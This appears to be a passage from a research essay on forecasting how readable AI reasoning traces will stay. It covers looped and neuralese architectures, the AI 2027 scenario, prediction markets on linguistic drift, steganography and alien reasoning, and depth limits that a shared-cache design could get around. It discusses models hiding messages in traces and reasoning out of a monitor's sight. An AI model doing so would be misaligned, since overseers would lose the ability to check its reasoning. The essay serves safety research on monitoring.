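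The last warning was about new architectures that let models reason internally. The dispute over Astra has made it the most prominent, but it isn't clear how much looping contributed to Astra's shorter traces. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested Ouro, ByteDance's family of looped models, at several loop depths on eight tasks. Changes in monitorability between four and eight loops did not correlate significantly with changes in trace length. So if looping does make models harder to monitor, shorter traces may not be the main reason.

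The list doesn't include better pretraining, which Wang, Low and colleagues later linked to reasoning without a trace and which now looks like its main cause. But elsewhere in the position paper, Korbak and colleagues distinguished models that need to write out their reasoning from models that merely tend to, and foresaw that fewer tasks would require writing as models learned to do more internally.

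A numerical forecast of the same effect was too slow. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* follows earlier work in which the same researchers fitted a trend to data from 2019 to April 2026. Their median prediction was that models could exceed a time horizon of 7 minutes without a reasoning trace by 2028, and they estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI released Astra about five months after the data ended. The researchers' lowest estimate of Astra's time horizon was above 7 minutes, and their most likely range included 30 minutes.

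Taylor and colleagues report that AISI had also expected some of the change to come more slowly than it did. Both groups were tracking the same few leading models, including Astra, so their forecasting errors are not fully independent.

### AI 2027 and its date for neuralese

The best-known date for latent reasoning comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. A fictional company called OpenBrain adds "neuralese recurrence and memory" to its models in March 2027. After each pass through the model, its internal state feeds into the next pass, and the models store long-term memories as lists of numbers instead of notes.

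The forecast behind the story is more cautious. *AI 2027* says that leading companies had probably not yet built their best models to pass internal state from one step to the next, and guesses that this was because it would slow training too much. An ordinary transformer can practice predicting every word of "This is an example" at once, because it already has the earlier words. If each step also needs the internal state from the step before, the model has to go through the sentence word by word. Reinforcement learning should lose less speed, because a model already writes its attempts one token at a time. *AI 2027* forecasts that the tradeoff will look much better by April 2027, because techniques will have improved and a larger share of training will happen after pretraining.

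That date hasn't arrived, and missing it would discredit the scenario only slightly. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, suggests in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with most of the team expecting things to take longer. The scenario also mentions that developers might instead train models to think in efficient artificial languages, or train English traces to look nice until models become good at hiding messages in them. It also mentions that the models that first automate AI research might still think in mostly faithful English.

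Recent work on architectures has found benefits from running some or all of a model's layers twice, but this is far from the open-ended recurrence in *AI 2027*. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, describes a looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, that runs its 22 layers twice. Its developers found that further passes brought little improvement and made training slower and less stable. A September 2026 study estimated that looping half the layers twice saves about 7% to 18% of training compute for the same quality.

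Raschka also describes an experiment much closer to the scenario. In August 2026, researchers built a 1-billion-parameter model that feeds each token's final internal state into the next step. Its traces on mathematics problems became shorter with no loss of accuracy, but the shortening disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, the blogger Lunt made the opposite forecast, that language models would still use text-based traces at the end of 2027. Lunt expected language models to plateau, which they haven't. Lunt also argued that recurrent models are hard to train and expensive to run because their computation is hard to do in parallel, and that argument has held up better.

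### Markets with a handful of traders

Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, set up several prediction markets to track whether monitoring would remain useful. Schulz's safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, has two parts. Developers first show that the model can't do anything catastrophic without its trace, and then that a monitor would notice any dangerous reasoning in the trace. The argument fails if the model stops writing its reasoning or writes it in a form the monitor can't understand.

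Schulz divides unreadable writing into linguistic drift, steganography and alien reasoning. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a market for each, titled *By what date will encoded reasoning via [category] be demonstrated*. The linguistic drift market covers traces in a language people can't read, the steganography market covers ordinary-looking text that carries hidden steps, and the alien reasoning market covers traces in normal language whose concepts even human experts can't follow.

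Two more of Schulz's markets, both on Manifold, concern latent reasoning: *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* and *By what date will all SOTA reasoning models use neuralese?* "SOTA" (state of the art) here covers roughly the three to five best models. Another Manifold market, on when the best model will reason in latent space, has looser criteria and no link to Schulz's paper.

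| What has to happen by January 1, 2027 | Date of the price | Traders | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic drift in a top model | October 2025 | 2 | 48% |
| Steganography in a top model | May 2026 | 2 | 35% |
| Alien reasoning in a top model | May 2026 | 2 | 24% |
| At least one top model uses neuralese | December 2025 | 7 | 38% |
| All top models use neuralese | December 2025 | 2 | 34% |
| The best model reasons in latent space | April 2026 | 16 | 39% |

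These prices are months old, and all predate Astra. They also come from so few traders that they are closer to individual opinions than to a crowd's judgment. Four days before the price in the table, Manifold's drift market had one trader and stood at 50% for every deadline from July 2026 to July 2029. The market probability that at least one top model would use neuralese by 2027 rose from 28% in late October 2025, with three traders, to 38% by mid-December, with seven.

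The two neuralese prices don't fit together well either. They implied a 38% chance that at least one top model would use neuralese by 2027 and a 34% chance that all of them would. If one did, the chance that all would was therefore 34/38, or about 89%. It is hard to see why every leading company would adopt a new architecture almost as soon as the first one did. With more traders, someone would probably have bet against such a small gap between the prices.

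Metaculus, another forecasting site, attracted more people. In August 2025, the 13 forecasters on its question *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) had a median date of June 19, 2027 for a public release. They gave a 25% chance of release before September 18, 2026, and about a 10% chance of release after January 1, 2030. By November 2025, there were 49 forecasters and the estimate had moved to December 1, 2027. That is still a small group, and many of them had probably read *AI 2027*.

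### Would o3 or Astra count?

Under the drift market's criteria, a model must develop "a completely different language that is not readable to humans". Common abbreviations and switches between human languages don't count, so R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese doesn't qualify. A reader with current knowledge of languages must be unable to reconstruct what the trace means, although the language still counts if people could learn to translate it from a large collection of examples. The model must also use the language by default, either in a significant share of cases or in particular domains, and removing it must reduce the model's capabilities.

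o3's vocabulary almost certainly doesn't meet these criteria. Most of its words keep their English meanings, and readers can usually guess what "vantage" or "watchers" refers to. Even Schoen, who considers drift the default, doesn't call these words a new language in *The unintelligibility is ours*. If the wording were stranger, the market's criteria would still require evidence that it helps o3 reason, and nobody has run the necessary test. The gibberish in o3's loops probably doesn't meet that requirement.

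The market measures only extreme linguistic drift, so a trader could be right to bet against it while believing that reward had already changed the meanings of many words. Overseers might have trouble with much milder drift, such as a trace in which five important words have new meanings and the rest is plain English.

Schulz's neuralese market also has a strict condition. The architecture must let an internal state pass through part of the network "an arbitrary number of times" without being turned into something discrete, such as a token. Raschka considers it highly likely that Astra uses looping, but notes that Pachocki's description of its depth as "within a factor of two of GPT-4" could also fit a model with additional ordinary layers. Either way, that limit on depth rules out an arbitrary number of passes, so Astra shouldn't count.

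Under the other latent-space market's rules, a model qualifies if it processes an internal state and runs the result through the same weights at least once more, without writing natural language in between. The market's creator has said that models with recurrence blocks count. If Astra loops at all, and the creator judges it to be the best model on tests such as FrontierMath and GPQA, this market could resolve "yes" while Schulz's resolves "no".

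A measure from Redwood Research shows how much separates the two standards. It estimates the longest chain of calculations a system can perform without passing through text. For a standard transformer, this is roughly

$$D \approx \text{layers} \times \bigl(4\lceil\log_2 h\rceil + \lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 17\bigr)$$

Here $h$ is how many numbers make up the model's internal state for each token, $n$ is the length of the text in tokens, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. If a model has 100 layers and an internal state of 8,192 numbers, and the text is 131,072 tokens long, the two logarithms are 13 and 17, so the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600.

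| Design | Unwritten depth |
|---|---|
| 100 layers, each run once | 8,600 |
| All the layers run twice | 17,200 |
| All the layers run ten times | 86,000 |
| 10,000 steps of latent reasoning | 86,000,000 |

Redwood found no open model with readable reasoning steps deeper than about 17,000, so running every layer of the example model twice would only bring it to the top of the existing range. Latent reasoning over a long problem is thousands of times deeper. But Redwood points out that even doubling the depth is equivalent to years of growth in ordinary models. It also says the public evidence on Astra is consistent with greater depth being a significant reason Astra is harder to monitor.

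A fixed number of loops per token doesn't guarantee a fixed depth. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a model that runs each token through up to ten loops but has memory for only five. Loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored, so the next token can read the result of loop 6 when it starts. The model can add about five loops of unwritten reasoning with every token this way. After 1,000 tokens, the chain could be about 5,000 loops long, and the tokens could be filler. Such a model might meet Schulz's condition even though no token gets more than ten loops. If Pachocki's limit covers the whole computation for a trace, it rules this out for Astra.

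The broadest market, Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"*, is based on the *AI 2027* scenario. It resolves "yes" if, by the end of 2030, people can't follow the thinking of a leading model that millions use. Its creator said this would probably include a trace that starts in readable language and becomes unintelligible through further training. In November 2025 the market stood at 86%, with about 20 traders. 1a3orn, a commenter, called the boundary of what counts as neuralese "pretty fuzzy". O3 is a borderline case, since people can follow most of what it writes but not all of it.

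### Putting the evidence together

Words changing their meaning, traces leaving out reasoning and a company adopting open-ended latent reasoning have different causes, so a forecaster should predict each separately instead of giving one number for "unreadable traces". The agent experiments are mainly about changes in meaning. They are good evidence about how such changes can happen, for example when an accidental usage survives because a partner adapts to it, but poor evidence about how fast they would happen in a model pretrained on trillions of tokens.

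The record of actual models is short, so it gives only a rough estimate of how often model families change the meanings of words in their reasoning traces. Suppose we count eight families (OpenAI's models, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi) and say that one has clearly done so. A simple rule for small samples adds one success and one failure to the count, which gives a chance of (1 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 20%, for the next family. But several of these families may have learned from the same traces. If they amount to only three independent cases, the same rule gives (1 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 40%. Outsiders can't check how many of the cases are independent. Some traces are also hidden, so a family may count as readable only because nobody outside the company has read enough of them.

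Forecasts should estimate the chance of drift separately for each policy a developer might follow, instead of adjusting for policy at the end. Suppose drift has a 40% chance if a developer does nothing to prevent it and a 10% chance if the developer uses clean examples and checks for changes in meaning. If there is a 75% chance that the developer takes these precautions, the overall chance of drift is 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 10%, or 17.5%. If there is only a 25% chance, it is 32.5%. A forecaster would learn more from knowing the developer's plans than from another small experiment with captions. Policy matters even more for latent reasoning, because a company has to choose the architecture before training begins.

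Developers can also change their policies in response to forecasts. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider monitorability when choosing architectures, and OpenAI researchers later said that the company had limited looping to keep its models' reasoning legible. If the company keeps that limit, the warning about new architectures will look too pessimistic, partly because a company acted on it. But a single decision about the next model could end the limit, so a forecast for 2030 needs a much wider range than one for the next release.
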